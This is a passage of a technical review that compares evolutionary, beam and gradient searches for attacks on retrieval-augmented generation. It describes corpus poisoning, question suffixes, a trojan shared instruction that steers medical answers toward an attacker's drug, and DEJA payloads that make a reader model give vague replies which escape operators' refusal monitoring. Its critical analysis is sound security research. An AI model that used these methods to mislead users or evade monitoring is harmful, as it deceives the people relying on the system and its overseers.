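The high rates on NFCorpus are partly due to its small size. Fifty planted passages add 1.4% to its 3,600 documents, and the top 20 results make up more than half a percent of the corpus. On Natural Questions, the largest corpus, 50 DIGA passages reached the top 20 for 5.2% of the questions and the top five for 1.7%. This suggests that an attacker who can plant only a small number of passages has little chance of getting them retrieved from a large, general corpus, at least with this method and retriever.

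Cheng Wang and colleagues conclude that DIGA consistently outperforms Vec2Text, but the table contradicts this for SciDocs with 50 passages and Natural Questions with ten. Their results also disagree with each other. A second table, for a test of transfer between question sets, repeats the experiment with 50 passages and the same retriever:

| Question set | DIGA, main table | DIGA, transfer table | Vec2Text, main table | Vec2Text, transfer table |
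|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciDocs | 20.3 | 30.1 | 26.5 | 28.6 |
| Natural Questions | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| FiQA | 14.3 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 11.9 |

The main and transfer tables rank DIGA and Vec2Text differently on two of the three datasets. Vec2Text is ahead on SciDocs only in the main table and on Natural Questions only in the transfer table. The paper doesn't explain this, so the safest reading is that the two methods had similar success rates with 50 passages. DIGA's advantage is that it needs no trained inversion model.

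### How much the evolution adds

One test compared different starting populations, again with 50 passages on NFCorpus.

| Tokens per passage | Start weighted by TF-IDF (ASR@20) | Random start (ASR@20) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.8 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 20.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 44.3 | 15.4 |

DIGA did better with 10 tokens and a weighted initialization than with 50 tokens and a random one. After 200 generations, the search had still not made up for the random start, which suggests that much of DIGA's success comes from its initial choice of words. The experiments do not show how much the genetic algorithm contributes. A useful control would be to draw 18,100 passages by TF-IDF, with no crossover or mutation, and keep the one closest to the centroid.

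*TROPT* (2026), a framework for optimising text, gives another reason to doubt that this problem needs a population-based search. It also aims passages at the average vector of a set of questions, and it uses random search against proprietary embedding models, which do not expose gradients. Its developers believe this is the most effective corpus-poisoning attack yet tested on such models. They report that ten passages in a corpus of 8 million were enough to appear in the search results for most questions about Harry Potter. Questions about one subject have similar vectors, so their average is a much better target than the average of a general question set. The test did not include a genetic algorithm, so it does not show which search is better.

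### Weak transfer

DIGA's passages rarely worked on question sets other than the one they were made for. In six combinations of source and target, the highest ASR@20 was 1.8%, for passages made from FiQA's financial questions and tested on SciDocs. Three combinations gave zero. Cheng Wang and colleagues describe DIGA as more transferable than Vec2Text, whose best result was 0.1%, but neither attack works in practice unless the attacker has questions similar to those users will ask. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) considers prior knowledge of users' questions unrealistic, and fits passages to other passages in the corpus instead.

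Changing the retriever also removed most of the effect. DIGA's passages reached the top 20 for 44.3% of NFCorpus questions with GTR-base, but for 7.3% with ANCE, another neural retriever, and 0.4% with DPR. HotFlip's rate fell from 71.2% to zero with both. With BM25, which matches words, DIGA's rate was 2.9% and Vec2Text's was 1.5%. These are about nine and five of the 323 questions, though the DIGA paper calls its result excellent transfer to word-based retrieval.

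### A brief test with a reader

All these results concern retrieval. A DIGA passage is a list of words that makes no claim for a language model to repeat, so an attacker has to attach a message to it. Cheng Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from Natural Questions, adding an instruction to claim not to know the answer. The model claimed not to know for 51% of the questions when it received five passages and 67% when it received ten.

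These figures cannot come from the main experiment's setting, where planted passages reached the top five for only 1.7% of Natural Questions, so the attack must have been fitted much more closely to the 100 questions. The paper also doesn't report how often GPT-3.5 would have claimed ignorance without the attack. The test shows that text made by DIGA can deliver an instruction to a reader model, but not how often this would happen with questions the attack was not fitted to.

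### Differential evolution

*DeRAG* (Wang and Yu, 2025) adds text to the user's question rather than to the corpus. It chooses a passage already in the corpus that does not answer the question, then searches for a short suffix to the question that makes the retriever rank that passage highly. The attacker must be able to add this suffix to someone else's question before it reaches the retriever, for example by controlling an application between the user and the system. This is a strong requirement, though the attacker does not have to plant anything in the corpus.

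The search uses differential evolution, which Storn and Price introduced in 1997 for problems with continuous variables. For each candidate x in the population, the algorithm picks three others, a, b and c, and computes

m = a + F(b − c),

where F is a scale factor, usually between 0.5 and 1. Suppose a is (2, 1), b is (4, 3), c is (3, 1) and F is 0.5. Then m is (2.5, 2). Crossover next builds a trial candidate by taking each component from either m or x, with at least one from m. If x is (1, 5), the trial might be (2.5, 5). The trial replaces x if its loss is no higher.

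The difference b − c sets the size and direction of the step. Early in the search, the candidates are far apart, so the steps are large. As they gather around a good solution, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer without any change to its settings. Each trial competes only with the candidate it would replace, which helps preserve variety.

Tokens have no natural arithmetic, so DeRAG first has to turn them into numbers. Wang and Yu mention two ways to do this. One uses each token's position in the vocabulary, but a small change in position can lead to a word with an unrelated meaning. The other uses the token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, and rounds the result of the arithmetic to the nearest real token.

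DeRAG's worked example shows a weakness of rounding to the nearest token. It computes m from the embeddings of three tokens, but the step is too small to reach another token, so m rounds back to a. If this happened every time, the search would only copy tokens between candidates, and no token missing from the initial population could enter a suffix. DeRAG might then work more like a simple genetic algorithm than like differential evolution on continuous variables. Comparing it with random token replacement under the same selection rule would show whether the embedding arithmetic helps.

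### What DeRAG optimises

DeRAG's loss measures how far the chosen passage is from the top k:

L(s) = max(0, t_k(s) − sim(q + s, d)).

Here, q + s is the question with suffix s, d is the chosen passage, and t_k(s) is the similarity of the passage currently in position k. If the tenth-best passage has a similarity of 0.82 and the chosen passage has 0.74, the loss is 0.08. The loss reaches zero when the chosen passage enters the top ten. Computing it requires the retriever's similarity scores, which an ordinary user of a RAG service would not see.

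The suffix changes the question's vector, so it changes the scores of all passages. A suffix that raises the chosen passage's similarity may raise its competitors' even more. Wang and Yu tested this by trying to move passages from rank 100 to rank 1 with five tokens. When the search maximised only similarity to the chosen passage, it succeeded for 1 to 7% of the questions, depending on the question set. With the loss above, it succeeded for 23 to 31%.

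The main version of DeRAG begins with one token and adds another only when the search stops improving. Another version always uses five tokens, which takes fewer steps but usually gives lower success rates.

### DeRAG's results

The table shows how often the chosen passage entered the top ten. GGPP is an earlier attack that uses the retriever's gradients, and both it and the random baseline add five tokens.

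| Question set | DeRAG | GGPP | Random tokens | Average tokens added by DeRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 57.3% | 45.8% | 11.5% | 2.3 |
| FiQA | 52.0% | 48.0% | 12.2% | 2.6 |
| FEVER | 51.5% | 54.5% | 15.2% | 2.8 |
| MS MARCO | 100% | 100% | 76.0% | 1.3 |

On the first three sets, the search succeeded about four times as often as random tokens, so it clearly contributes. On MS MARCO, random tokens succeeded for three quarters of the questions, which makes the 100% much less impressive. DeRAG and GGPP are too close to tell which is better from 100 questions per set. When the goal was first place on MS MARCO, though, GGPP succeeded for 83% of the questions and DeRAG for 57%.

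The test was easier than a real attack would be. Wang and Yu sampled 1,000 documents from each corpus, so the top ten covered 1% of the collection. They also used vectors from the standard BERT-base model, which has no extra training for retrieval. The results show that a few tokens can redirect a weak retriever in a small collection, but they are poor evidence about a well-trained retriever searching millions of passages.

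The search averaged about 2,900 to 3,400 steps on the three harder sets. Wang and Yu point out that the count falls to dozens or hundreds when measured in generations. But an attacker who pays for each query would care about the number of suffixes tested, which is much larger.

Lengthening the suffix helped up to about four tokens, after which additional tokens added little. This plateau may reflect the fixed number of search steps rather than a limit on how much a suffix can influence the retriever. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so there are about 2.6 × 10^22 possible five-token suffixes, and the search may have missed better long suffixes.

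The position of the added text may also matter. For FiQA, a suffix put the chosen passage first for 31 of 100 questions, and trying a prefix as well raised this to 45. Wang and Yu take this as evidence that attacks at different positions complement each other. The gain would also seem to conflict with the insensitivity to word order that DIGA exploits. But a second search gives the attacker another chance even if position makes no difference, so the 45 should be compared with the result of two independent searches for a suffix.

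### Effects on answers

Wang and Yu evaluated answers to 500 questions each from SQuAD and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. They used five-token suffixes and gave the reader ten passages. Exact match (EM) fell from 32.2% to 23.6% on SQuAD and from 78.2% to 66.6% on NQ-Open.

On NQ-Open, the unrelated passage entered the top ten for 99.8% of the questions, yet EM fell by only 11.6 points, presumably because the other passages still contained the information needed to answer. On SQuAD, the passage entered the top ten for 53.4% of the questions. EM was 5.3% on questions where the passage ranked first and 16.2% where it ranked lower in the top ten. These questions may have been harder even without the attack, since retrieval is easier to redirect when a question has weak matches in the corpus.

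The experiment has no control with random suffixes, so some of the loss could come from the extra words alone. They may confuse the reader or push useful passages out of the top ten, even if the chosen passage has no effect.

### AIP and shared instructions

Many people add a standard instruction to their questions, such as one asking for affordable treatments and a clear explanation, and they often copy it from GitHub, Reddit or social media. *AIP* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe et al., 2025) considers an attacker who publishes an instruction that looks helpful and plants five documents in the corpus. When a user adds the instruction to a question about a chosen subject, such as parasites, the attacker wants the retriever to return the planted documents and the reader to recommend the attacker's product. The attacker wants questions about other subjects to get normal answers, so that people keep using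 the instruction.

AIP stands for adversarial instructional prompt. Chaturvedi and colleagues present the attack as more realistic than ones that alter users' questions, since users add the instruction themselves. But it still changes the input to the retriever, and it requires write access to the corpus. It also depends on people who adopt the instruction using a system whose corpus contains the planted documents.

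AIP works in three stages. First, a language model writes a natural-sounding but uncommon phrase and works it into both the instruction and the documents. This shared phrase draws their vectors together. The model revises it until automatic scores for fluency and closeness to the original instruction pass set thresholds. Second, a language model rewrites sample questions, keeping only versions sufficiently different from those already collected.

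In the third stage, a genetic algorithm evolves the instruction and documents together, replacing words with synonyms. Its fitness function is

f = λ₁f₁ − λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃,

where the weights λ lie between 0 and 1, and each term is an average cosine similarity:

- f₁ compares the planted documents with the instruction plus a question on the chosen subject.
- f₂ compares the clean documents with the same text.
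- f₃ compares the clean documents with the instruction plus a question on another subject.

Suppose all three weights are 1 and the terms are f₁ = 0.80, f₂ = 0.60 and f₃ = 0.70, for a fitness of 0.80 − 0.60 + 0.70 = 0.90. A synonym that raises f₁ to 0.85 but lowers f₃ to 0.62 gives 0.87, so the search would rank the original higher. Unlike GARAG, which keeps its two objectives separate, AIP lets a gain on one term offset a loss on another, to a degree that depends on the weights.

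This function has no term that lowers the planted documents' similarity to questions on other subjects, even though those questions also contain the shared phrase. Raising f₃ therefore helps only if the clean documents gain more than the planted ones. The function also has no term for whether the reader recommends the product. That depends on the documents' claims, which a language model writes before the evolution begins.

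### What the 95.23% counts

AIP's headline success rate is 95.23% on MedSquad, a collection of medical questions and answers. This is the share of questions on the chosen subject for which the system gave the attacker's answer, with the instruction in place and the five documents in the corpus. DIGA and DeRAG mostly measure ranks instead of answers.

The figure is the average for three instructions, each promoting a different drug, with success rates of 100%, 95.23% and 90.47%. These and most of the paper's other percentages for single instructions are multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 test questions per instruction. That average would then be 60 successes out of 63. Chaturvedi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the test questions by rephrasing base questions, so the questions are less varied than 63 unrelated ones would be.

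| Collection | Success without the genetic algorithm | Success with it | Correct answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSquad | 71.42% | 95.23% | 60.32% |
| AmazonQA | 41.20% | 91.66% | 44.05% |
| MoviesQA | 71.40% | 93.64% | 39.67% |

The genetic algorithm added between 22 and 50 points. This is better evidence for evolutionary search than the DIGA experiments, because both versions use the same kind of instruction and documents. It does not show that a population was necessary, since a greedy search over synonyms might have done as well.

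PoisonedRAG reached 28.57% on MedSquad in the same study, far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG tailors its documents to particular questions, but Chaturvedi and colleagues tested it on rephrased ones. AIP also has an advantage over PoisonedRAG because every test question comes with text written by the attacker.

As with PoisonedRAG, the planted documents can fill all five places, so retrieving more passages tests the reader better. For one instruction on MedSquad, the success rate stayed at 100% when the system retrieved 20 passages, at least 15 of which must have been clean. With five passages, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 always gave the attacker's answer, while Gemini gave it for 80.95% of the questions. However, these questions ask for a recommendation, and the planted documents praise a product for exactly the qualities requested in the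 instruction. A reader might give the attacker's answer less often when a question has a single correct answer that other passages support.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also report that the adversarial instruction improved answers on other subjects. On MedSquad, for example, 60.32% of answers were correct with the instruction, compared with 44.43% when the questions had a few added keywords, such as "cost-effective". A full instruction without the hidden phrase might have helped as much or more.

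The attack is sensitive to the wording of both the instruction and the user's question. Changing one random word in the instruction lowered success on MedSquad from 95.23% to 83.33%, and changing five lowered it to 76.29%. Questions that asked for a "medication" or "treatment" always triggered the attack, but some that asked for a "medicine" did not.

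## TPARAG and SilentRetrieval: searching over tokens without a genetic algorithm

The experiments on DIGA, DeRAG and AIP do not show whether a simpler search would have worked as well as an evolutionary one. TPARAG, from *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, and Qian's *SilentRetrieval*, both from 2026, search without a genetic algorithm. Both optimize passages token by token and, like GARAG, aim to mislead the retriever and the reader. Comparing their steps with GARAG's shows which parts of the procedure are specific to evolutionary search.

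### How TPARAG builds its passages

TPARAG plants five false passages for each question. The attacker must know the question, the correct answer and, in the main version, the five passages the system would normally retrieve. The search uses a small open language model in place of the real reader, which receives only the finished passages.

The small model first rewrites each of the five passages so that it no longer supports the correct answer, changing little else. As the model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and TPARAG records the most probable tokens at each position as alternatives.

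TPARAG then uses a program that labels names, dates and places to limit which tokens it can replace. If the correct answer is a date, it replaces only tokens in dates. Suppose the rewritten passage says that the Forth Bridge opened in "May 1887", with two recorded alternatives for the month and two for the year. These give 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 new versions. TPARAG draws 20 candidates per passage by randomly replacing up to 20% of the tokens. The model computed the alternatives for each position from the words it had originally written before that position, so several replacements together may read less naturally than one.

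A candidate must be more similar to the question than the least similar of the five original passages. Among those that pass, TPARAG keeps the one from which the small model is least likely to produce the correct answer. The white-box version measures similarity with the target retriever, and the black-box version uses Sentence-BERT, a public text encoder. With five rounds, the search scores at most 5 × 20 × 5 = 500 candidates per question, or 100 for each planted passage. GARAG scores 275 to 525 for a single passage and needs the target reader's probabilities for each candidate.

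Unlike GARAG, TPARAG targets the correct answer directly, so a wrong reply shows that the reader accepted a false statement, as with PoisonedRAG.

### What is missing from TPARAG

The TPARAG paper uses some evolutionary terms, calling the rewritten passages parents and describing how the attack recombines tokens. Random replacement acts as a kind of mutation, and the two tests serve as a fitness function. But TPARAG has no crossover, because it only combines tokens from the lists recorded for one passage. A useful change in one passage can never reach another, whereas DIGA joins the beginning of one parent to the end of another.

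TPARAG also has no lasting population. It works on five passages at once, but they do not compete, and it keeps only the best candidate for each, which makes it a greedy search over randomly drawn candidates. GARAG can keep one passage that ranks well and another that misleads the reader, in case a later combination does both, while TPARAG would discard one of them. Whether this counts as evolutionary search is partly a matter of definition, since evolution strategies, another family of evolutionary algorithms, can also keep a single parent and pick the best of its offspring.

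Zizhong Li and colleagues write that the chosen passage becomes the input to the next round, but their pseudocode rewrites the original passages in every round. If the code follows the pseudocode, each round is an independent attempt.

### What TPARAG achieved

The main experiment used 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects. The system searched Wikipedia with Contriever, returned five passages and used GPT-4o as the reader. The table gives exact match (EM) under the black-box versions of TPARAG and PoisonedRAG.

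| Attacker's small model | Natural Questions, TPARAG / PoisonedRAG | TriviaQA, TPARAG / PoisonedRAG | PopQA, TPARAG / PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68 / 66 | 78 / 77 | 48 / 42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65 / 74 | 56 / 91 | 28 / 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 / 72 | 58 / 77 | 7 / 38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 / 50 | 68 / 69 | 32 / 24 |
| No attack | 82 | 97 | 92 |
| No retrieval | 67 | 94 | 70 |

In 11 of the 12 cases, GPT-4o did worse under TPARAG than with no retrieval, so the planted passages overrode some answers it would have given from training. TPARAG lowered EM further than PoisonedRAG in only seven of the 12 comparisons, although the paper's abstract claims that it consistently outperforms earlier attacks. Six of those seven used Qwen2.5 7B or Mistral. PoisonedRAG involves almost no search, so its results with the other two models give reason to doubt that TPARAG's token replacements cause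 its effect.

Zizhong Li and colleagues also adopted GARAG's joint success rate, the share of passages that outscore their originals and make the correct answer less likely, with the small model supplying the probability. The rate ranged from 64.5 to 81.2% in the black-box tests, but it again predicted the replies poorly. EM was 56 with Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, where 65.1% of the passages succeeded, but 83 with a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, where 82.4% did. On LongForm-C, a set of writing tasks, the rate was 63 to 72%, while overlap with the reference text fell only from 25.1 to between 22.1 and 24.0. GPT-4o scored 25.0 on those tasks without retrieval, so retrieval had not helped even before the attack.

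The TPARAG paper's claim to beat GARAG relies on figures copied from Cho and colleagues, who used Mistral 7B as the reader. On Natural Questions, GARAG lowered EM from 100 to 63.9, and white-box TPARAG with Mistral as the attacker's model lowered it from 82 to 52. TPARAG's final score was lower, but GARAG caused the larger drop, 36 points compared with 30. On TriviaQA, TPARAG caused the larger drop, 45 points compared with 34. Neither result shows which search is better, because the readers differed and GARAG altered only one passage per question.

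Some of TPARAG's other tests, all on Natural Questions, come closer to isolating the search:

- Raising the limit on replaced tokens from zero to 80% lowered EM but also made the passages less likely to outscore their originals. With a limit of zero, only the rewriting remains, so the token replacements do contribute something.
- Drawing more candidates, up to 50 per passage, lowered EM further. Beyond 30, retrieval success declined, probably because the final choice depends only on the correct answer's probability.
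- Without the original passages to rewrite, EM with Mistral rose from 45 to 68, while with Gemma it fell slightly, from 55 to 52. For Mistral, the starting text evidently mattered a great deal.

A useful control would be to generate complete rewrites with the small model, score them using the same 500 evaluations, and keep the best ones. If these did as much damage as the texts found by the token search, the search would be unnecessary.

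### How SilentRetrieval uses beam search

SilentRetrieval plants one passage per question and aims for a false answer chosen beforehand. It needs white-box access to a retriever, because gradients tell it which tokens to change. The search starts from the passage that ranks first for the question, adjusted to about 100 tokens, and maximises

sim(q, d) − 0.1 × max(0, PPL(d) − 50).

Here, sim is the similarity between question and passage, and PPL is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30. Qian measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model, and set the limit at 50, near the 95th percentile for ordinary Natural Questions passages, which averaged 28.4.

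Each iteration uses gradients to select three positions and ten promising replacements for each, giving 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. A standard beam search of width five would try the ten options at the first position and keep the best five. It would then try ten options at the second position with each of those five, keep the best five again, and repeat this at the third. That takes 10 + 50 + 50 = 110 evaluations instead of 1,000, but it can miss the best combination if that combination's first change scores poorly on its own. Changing several tokens together allows the search to replace a noun and its verb at once so that they fit, whereas a search that changes one token at a time would have to accept an awkward sentence in between.

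The five candidates in the beam resemble a small population, but they never exchange parts, and only one passage continues to the next iteration. The search is also deterministic, as the pseudocode describes it. If the best combination exceeds the perplexity limit, the passage stays the same, so the next iteration would compute the same gradients and fail in the same way. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* describes a similar problem in HotFlip and solves it by trying lower-ranked replacements. A genetic algorithm would try different candidates in the next generation because its mutations are random.

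After the search, a language model adds text that supports the false answer and matches the passage's style. This second stage targets the reader model, which the beam search doesn't use.

### What SilentRetrieval achieved

Qian used 3,452 questions from Natural Questions with a corpus of 361,000 passages, Contriever as the retriever and Llama 2 7B as the reader. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged that the reply endorsed the false answer. Qian also reimplemented four earlier attacks for this setting, including *Joint-GCG* (2025), which uses gradients from both the retriever and the reader.

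| Attack | In the top ten (%) | False answer endorsed (%) | Perplexity | Minutes per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues' 2023 attack | 72.3 | 38.4 | 847.2 | 8 |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6 | 48.2 | 412.6 | 12 |
| GASLITE | 76.8 | 44.1 | 38.6 | 18 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2 | 62.8 | 156.3 | 35 |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6 | 57.5 | 32.4 | 15 |

SilentRetrieval combined the highest retrieval rate with the most fluent text, but Joint-GCG misled the reader more often. On the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, SilentRetrieval reached the top ten for 81.3% of questions and succeeded for 54.8%. The success rate depends heavily on the criterion. On Natural Questions, it would be 68.9% if the false answer only had to appear somewhere in the reply, and 38.9% if the reader also had to endorse it for three rewordings of the question. PoisonedRAG's success rate of 48.2% is about half the 97% that Zou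 and colleagues reported with five planted passages and a simple text match.

The success rate with the other three readers was between 48.6% and 54.2%, but none of the four readers is newer than 2023. The passages also reached the top ten with five retrievers that the search had not used, for an average of 64.7% of the questions. Li and colleagues found almost no such transfer for HotFlip passages. SilentRetrieval's advantage may come mostly from its starting text, a real passage about the question that any good retriever should rank highly.

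The ablations compare beam search with changing one token at a time:

| Version | In the top ten (%) | False answer endorsed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, then added text | 84.6 | 57.5 |
| One token at a time, then added text | 79.8 | 53.1 |
| Added text without a search | 38.2 | 14.7 |
| Beam search without added text | 84.6 | 21.3 |

Beam search gained 4.8 points in retrieval, more than the margin of error of 1.5 to 2 points. But Qian does not report how many candidates each search scored. Beam search normally scores more per iteration, so its lead could come from scoring more candidates overall.

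The last two rows raise doubts about the measurements. With no false claim in the planted passage, the reader still appeared to endorse the false answer for 21.3% of the questions, more than when the attacker added the claim without a search. Some of the 57.5% may therefore not be due to the attack. The retrieval rate is also identical with and without the added text, even though adding text to the unsearched passage pushed it out of the top ten for most questions. Qian explains that the search prepares the passage to keep its rank after the addition, but the search's objective does not account for the text to be added.

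### The missing comparison at an equal budget

No study of attacks on RAG appears to have compared evolutionary, beam and gradient search at an equal query budget. The GARAG paper compared its search with HotFlip and deletion scoring, but gave the methods different objectives. Qian's attacks took 8 to 35 minutes per passage. *Joint-GCG* compares gradient attacks after 64 steps each, although a step can require more computation in one method than another.

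Two other studies control the budget more carefully but say nothing about evolution. *TROPT* ranks 14 text optimisers at equal computing cost, including on corpus poisoning, but its reported results concern gradient, random and beam methods, and its poisoning test has no reader. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* gives its own method, HotFlip and random replacement the same 2,000 steps, with 150 candidates per step, to build a single 30-token passage. On Natural Questions, with a corpus of 10,000 passages, the passage reached the top 20 at these rates:

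| Retriever | New gradient method | HotFlip | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 92.5% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| ANCE | 80.9% | 65.7% | 31.0% |
| DPR | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Gradients helped greatly against ANCE and hardly at all against DPR, so a comparison of search methods on a single retriever could be misleading.

The best model for the missing test is still Yoo and colleagues' study of text classifiers. They allowed every method the same changes and measured success at budgets of up to 20,000 queries. Across 15 scenarios, the genetic algorithm used more queries than a beam search of width eight in 11, and had a higher success rate in only one. Particle swarm optimisation did slightly better than beam search but typically needed about six times as many queries. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found that simple word-replacement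 rules, which never query the target while choosing words, achieved substantial success with about a tenth of the queries. They concluded that the standard tasks were too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research. A RAG test would therefore need a baseline with no search and a task hard enough for search to matter.

The evaluation budget would affect which methods can compete. For a 100-word passage with four possible misspellings per word, a full greedy search tries all 400 changes before making one, so neither it nor a beam search could complete a second step within GARAG's maximum of 525 evaluations. A simple method could instead rank the words by deleting each in turn, which takes 100 evaluations, and then try four misspellings on each of the top 20, which takes another 80. The total of 180 is about a third of GARAG's maximum, and this method is probably the strongest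 alternative to GARAG at that budget.

A fair test would give every method the same questions, starting passages, permitted changes and scores for retrieval and the reader. It would count reader evaluations, which take more compute, separately from retriever encodings, and include the compute used for gradients. Random methods would need several runs. The final measure should be how often the complete system answers wrongly at several budgets, including on reworded questions. To find out what evolution contributes, researchers could also run the genetic algorithm without crossover, and then with a population of one, using the same total number of evaluations.

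## DEJA: evolving passages that make the reader evasive

The attacks described so far search by changing letters, words or tokens. Several also use a language model, but only to write a starting text or to add a claim to the finished passage. DEJA (Deceptive Evolutionary Jamming Attack) uses a language model within the search to rewrite whole paragraphs in each generation. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, published at ACL, a leading language processing conference. DEJA also has a new aim, which is to make the reader give a fluent, on-topic reply without a usable answer, rather than a false answer. The paper calls this a soft failure.

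### The earlier jamming attack

DEJA follows an attack that makes the reader refuse to answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this "jamming" and plant one "blocker" document per question to cause it. Their attacker knows the exact question and can keep editing the document, but sees only the system's replies.

The blocker is the question followed by 50 tokens chosen by a search. Including the question gets the blocker retrieved over 97% of the time. At each step, the search picks one of the 50 positions at random, tries 32 replacement tokens there and sends the question to the system once for each version. It keeps the version whose reply is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal, as measured by a public embedding model. This gives the attacker a graded score from the reply text alone, whereas GARAG's search needs the reader's probabilities to get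 one.

A search took 160 steps on average, or about 5,000 queries. Across six open readers, two retrievers and two question sets, the blockers stopped the system from answering 28 to 73% of the questions it had answered before.

This method is hill climbing, which keeps only one candidate at a time. Shafran and colleagues compared it with a genetic algorithm from AutoDAN, an attack on chatbots' safety rules, using 20 questions, three target refusals and the same number of candidates per step. For the three refusals, hill climbing succeeded on 45, 30 and 45% of the questions, and the genetic algorithm on 35, 50 and 50% when its documents also began with the question. The averages of 40 and 45% differ by one question in 20, so the test gives no real evidence that keeping a population of candidates helps. The total number of queries may also have differed.

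A filter could easily spot the blockers, because their average perplexity was 291, compared with 16 for clean passages. Rewording the question also lowered their success rate to between 2 and 16%. Blockers made for one open reader jammed another on at most 19% of the questions.

### Why the target is a vague answer

Wentao Zhang and colleagues argue that refusals are conspicuous and that an operator can detect them by looking for standard phrases. A vague reply has no such phrases, and a user may assume that the corpus simply lacks the information. In their tests, a standard refusal classifier flagged almost none of the replies DEJA produced.

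Shafran and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that refusals are stealthy because language models often refuse and a user cannot fact-check a refusal. Both arguments have merit because they concern different observers. A single user has little reason to suspect one refusal, but an operator who counts refusals could notice a sudden increase on one subject. Soft failures would mainly help an attacker avoid the operator's monitoring.

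A soft failure can still contain the correct answer. In one example, about where a film is set, the attacked reply names the right lake, but only as one of three possibilities, and advises the user to consult other sources. GARAG's accuracy measure would count this reply as correct. The other two lakes are false information, so the boundary between a soft failure and an ordinary wrong answer is less clear than the definition implies.

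### Three parts, one of which evolves

A DEJA document consists of the user's question, a "hook" and a "payload". The question helps the document rank highly. The hook contains many words related to the question and leads into the payload, which gives the reader reasons not to commit to an answer.

Before the search begins, a language model chooses one of six general strategies to suit the question, then writes the hook and the first payloads around that strategy. The search evolves only the payload and keeps the question and the hook fixed.

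Unlike GARAG's, the fitness function therefore does not measure retrieval. In the experiments, the question and hook alone put the document in the top five for 94 to 100% of the questions. In the fitness formula, the reader also answers from the adversarial document alone. If the code follows the formula, the search does not test whether a payload still works when the reader also sees true passages, although the final evaluation does.

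### Language models as mutation and crossover operators

Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, showed that a language model can carry out crossover. They give the model a few parent texts in a row and take what it writes next as the child. This works because language models learn to continue patterns, so the next text tends to share what the parents have in common. The method needs no special rules for each kind of text, and the researchers expect it to improve as language models do.

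*EvoPrompt* (2023) instead evolves prompts by giving the model written instructions for each operator. In its version of differential evolution, the model finds the parts where two prompts differ, changes those parts and combines the result with a third prompt. DeRAG did these steps as arithmetic on token vectors and had to round the result to a real token. Rounding is unnecessary when a language model works directly on the text.

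DEJA also uses instructions, and has four operators:

- A small revision changes the wording of one payload while keeping its general argument.
- Crossover merges the strongest points of two payloads into a new one.
- A larger mutation approaches the same strategy from a new angle, so that the population does not become too uniform.
- Feedback correction has a judge model explain why a reply missed the target, then revises the payload accordingly.

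These operators use more guidance than GARAG's. The instructions for a small revision include whether the reply should become more or less useful, and crossover takes both parents' scores into account. The search therefore resembles revising a draft in response to comments, except that it works with a small population of drafts.

DEJA produces fluent passages with almost no extra effort, whereas SilentRetrieval needed a perplexity penalty to keep its passages fluent. But DEJA's attack depends on the model that writes the passages. Shafran and colleagues also tried blockers written by a language model without any search. GPT-4 sometimes refused to write them, and replacing it with Claude 3 Opus halved the success rate on average.

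### The Answer Utility Score and the fitness function

The Answer Utility Score (AUS) measures how useful a reply is, from 1.0 to 5.0. GPT-4.1 mini assigns it based on whether the reply resolves the question, how specific its facts are, and how much of it is new information rather than padding. Replies scoring below 2.0 are refusals, which the paper calls hard failures, and those scoring from 2.0 to 3.5 are soft failures. Replies scoring from 3.6 to 3.9 are relevant but lack important details, and those scoring 4.0 or higher answer the question.

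If u is the score of the reply that a payload produces, the payload's fitness is

F = 1 / (D(u) + ε), where D(u) = |u − 3.0| × 1.5 if u > 3.5, and |u − 3.0| otherwise.

The target score is 3.0, and an ε of 0.01 prevents division by zero. A payload whose reply scores 4.0 has D = 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.5 and a fitness of 1/1.51, or about 0.66.

| Reply's score | Type of reply | D(u) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
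| 5.0 | Complete answer | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 4.0 | Useful answer | 1.5 | 0.66 |
| 3.6 | Lacks important details | 0.9 | 1.10 |
| 3.5 | Soft failure | 0.5 | 1.96 |
| 3.0 | Soft failure, on target | 0 | 100 |
| 2.0 | Soft failure | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | Refusal | 2.0 | 0.50 |

The factor of 1.5 ranks a blunt refusal above a complete answer, which would otherwise have the same fitness. The refusal still ranks below a useful answer with a score of 4.0. This order does not quite match the definition of success, since a reply at 3.6 ranks above one at 2.0, though only the reply at 2.0 counts as a soft failure.

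The jump to 100 at the target doesn't affect selection, which uses only the ranking. Sorting the payloads by D(u), lowest first, would keep the same ones.

The population holds five payloads. In each generation, the operators produce five more, and the best five of the ten survive. The search stops when the best reply scores between 2.9 and 3.1, or after ten generations. It may therefore continue after a payload has produced a soft failure, to get closer to 3.0.

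### Success rates

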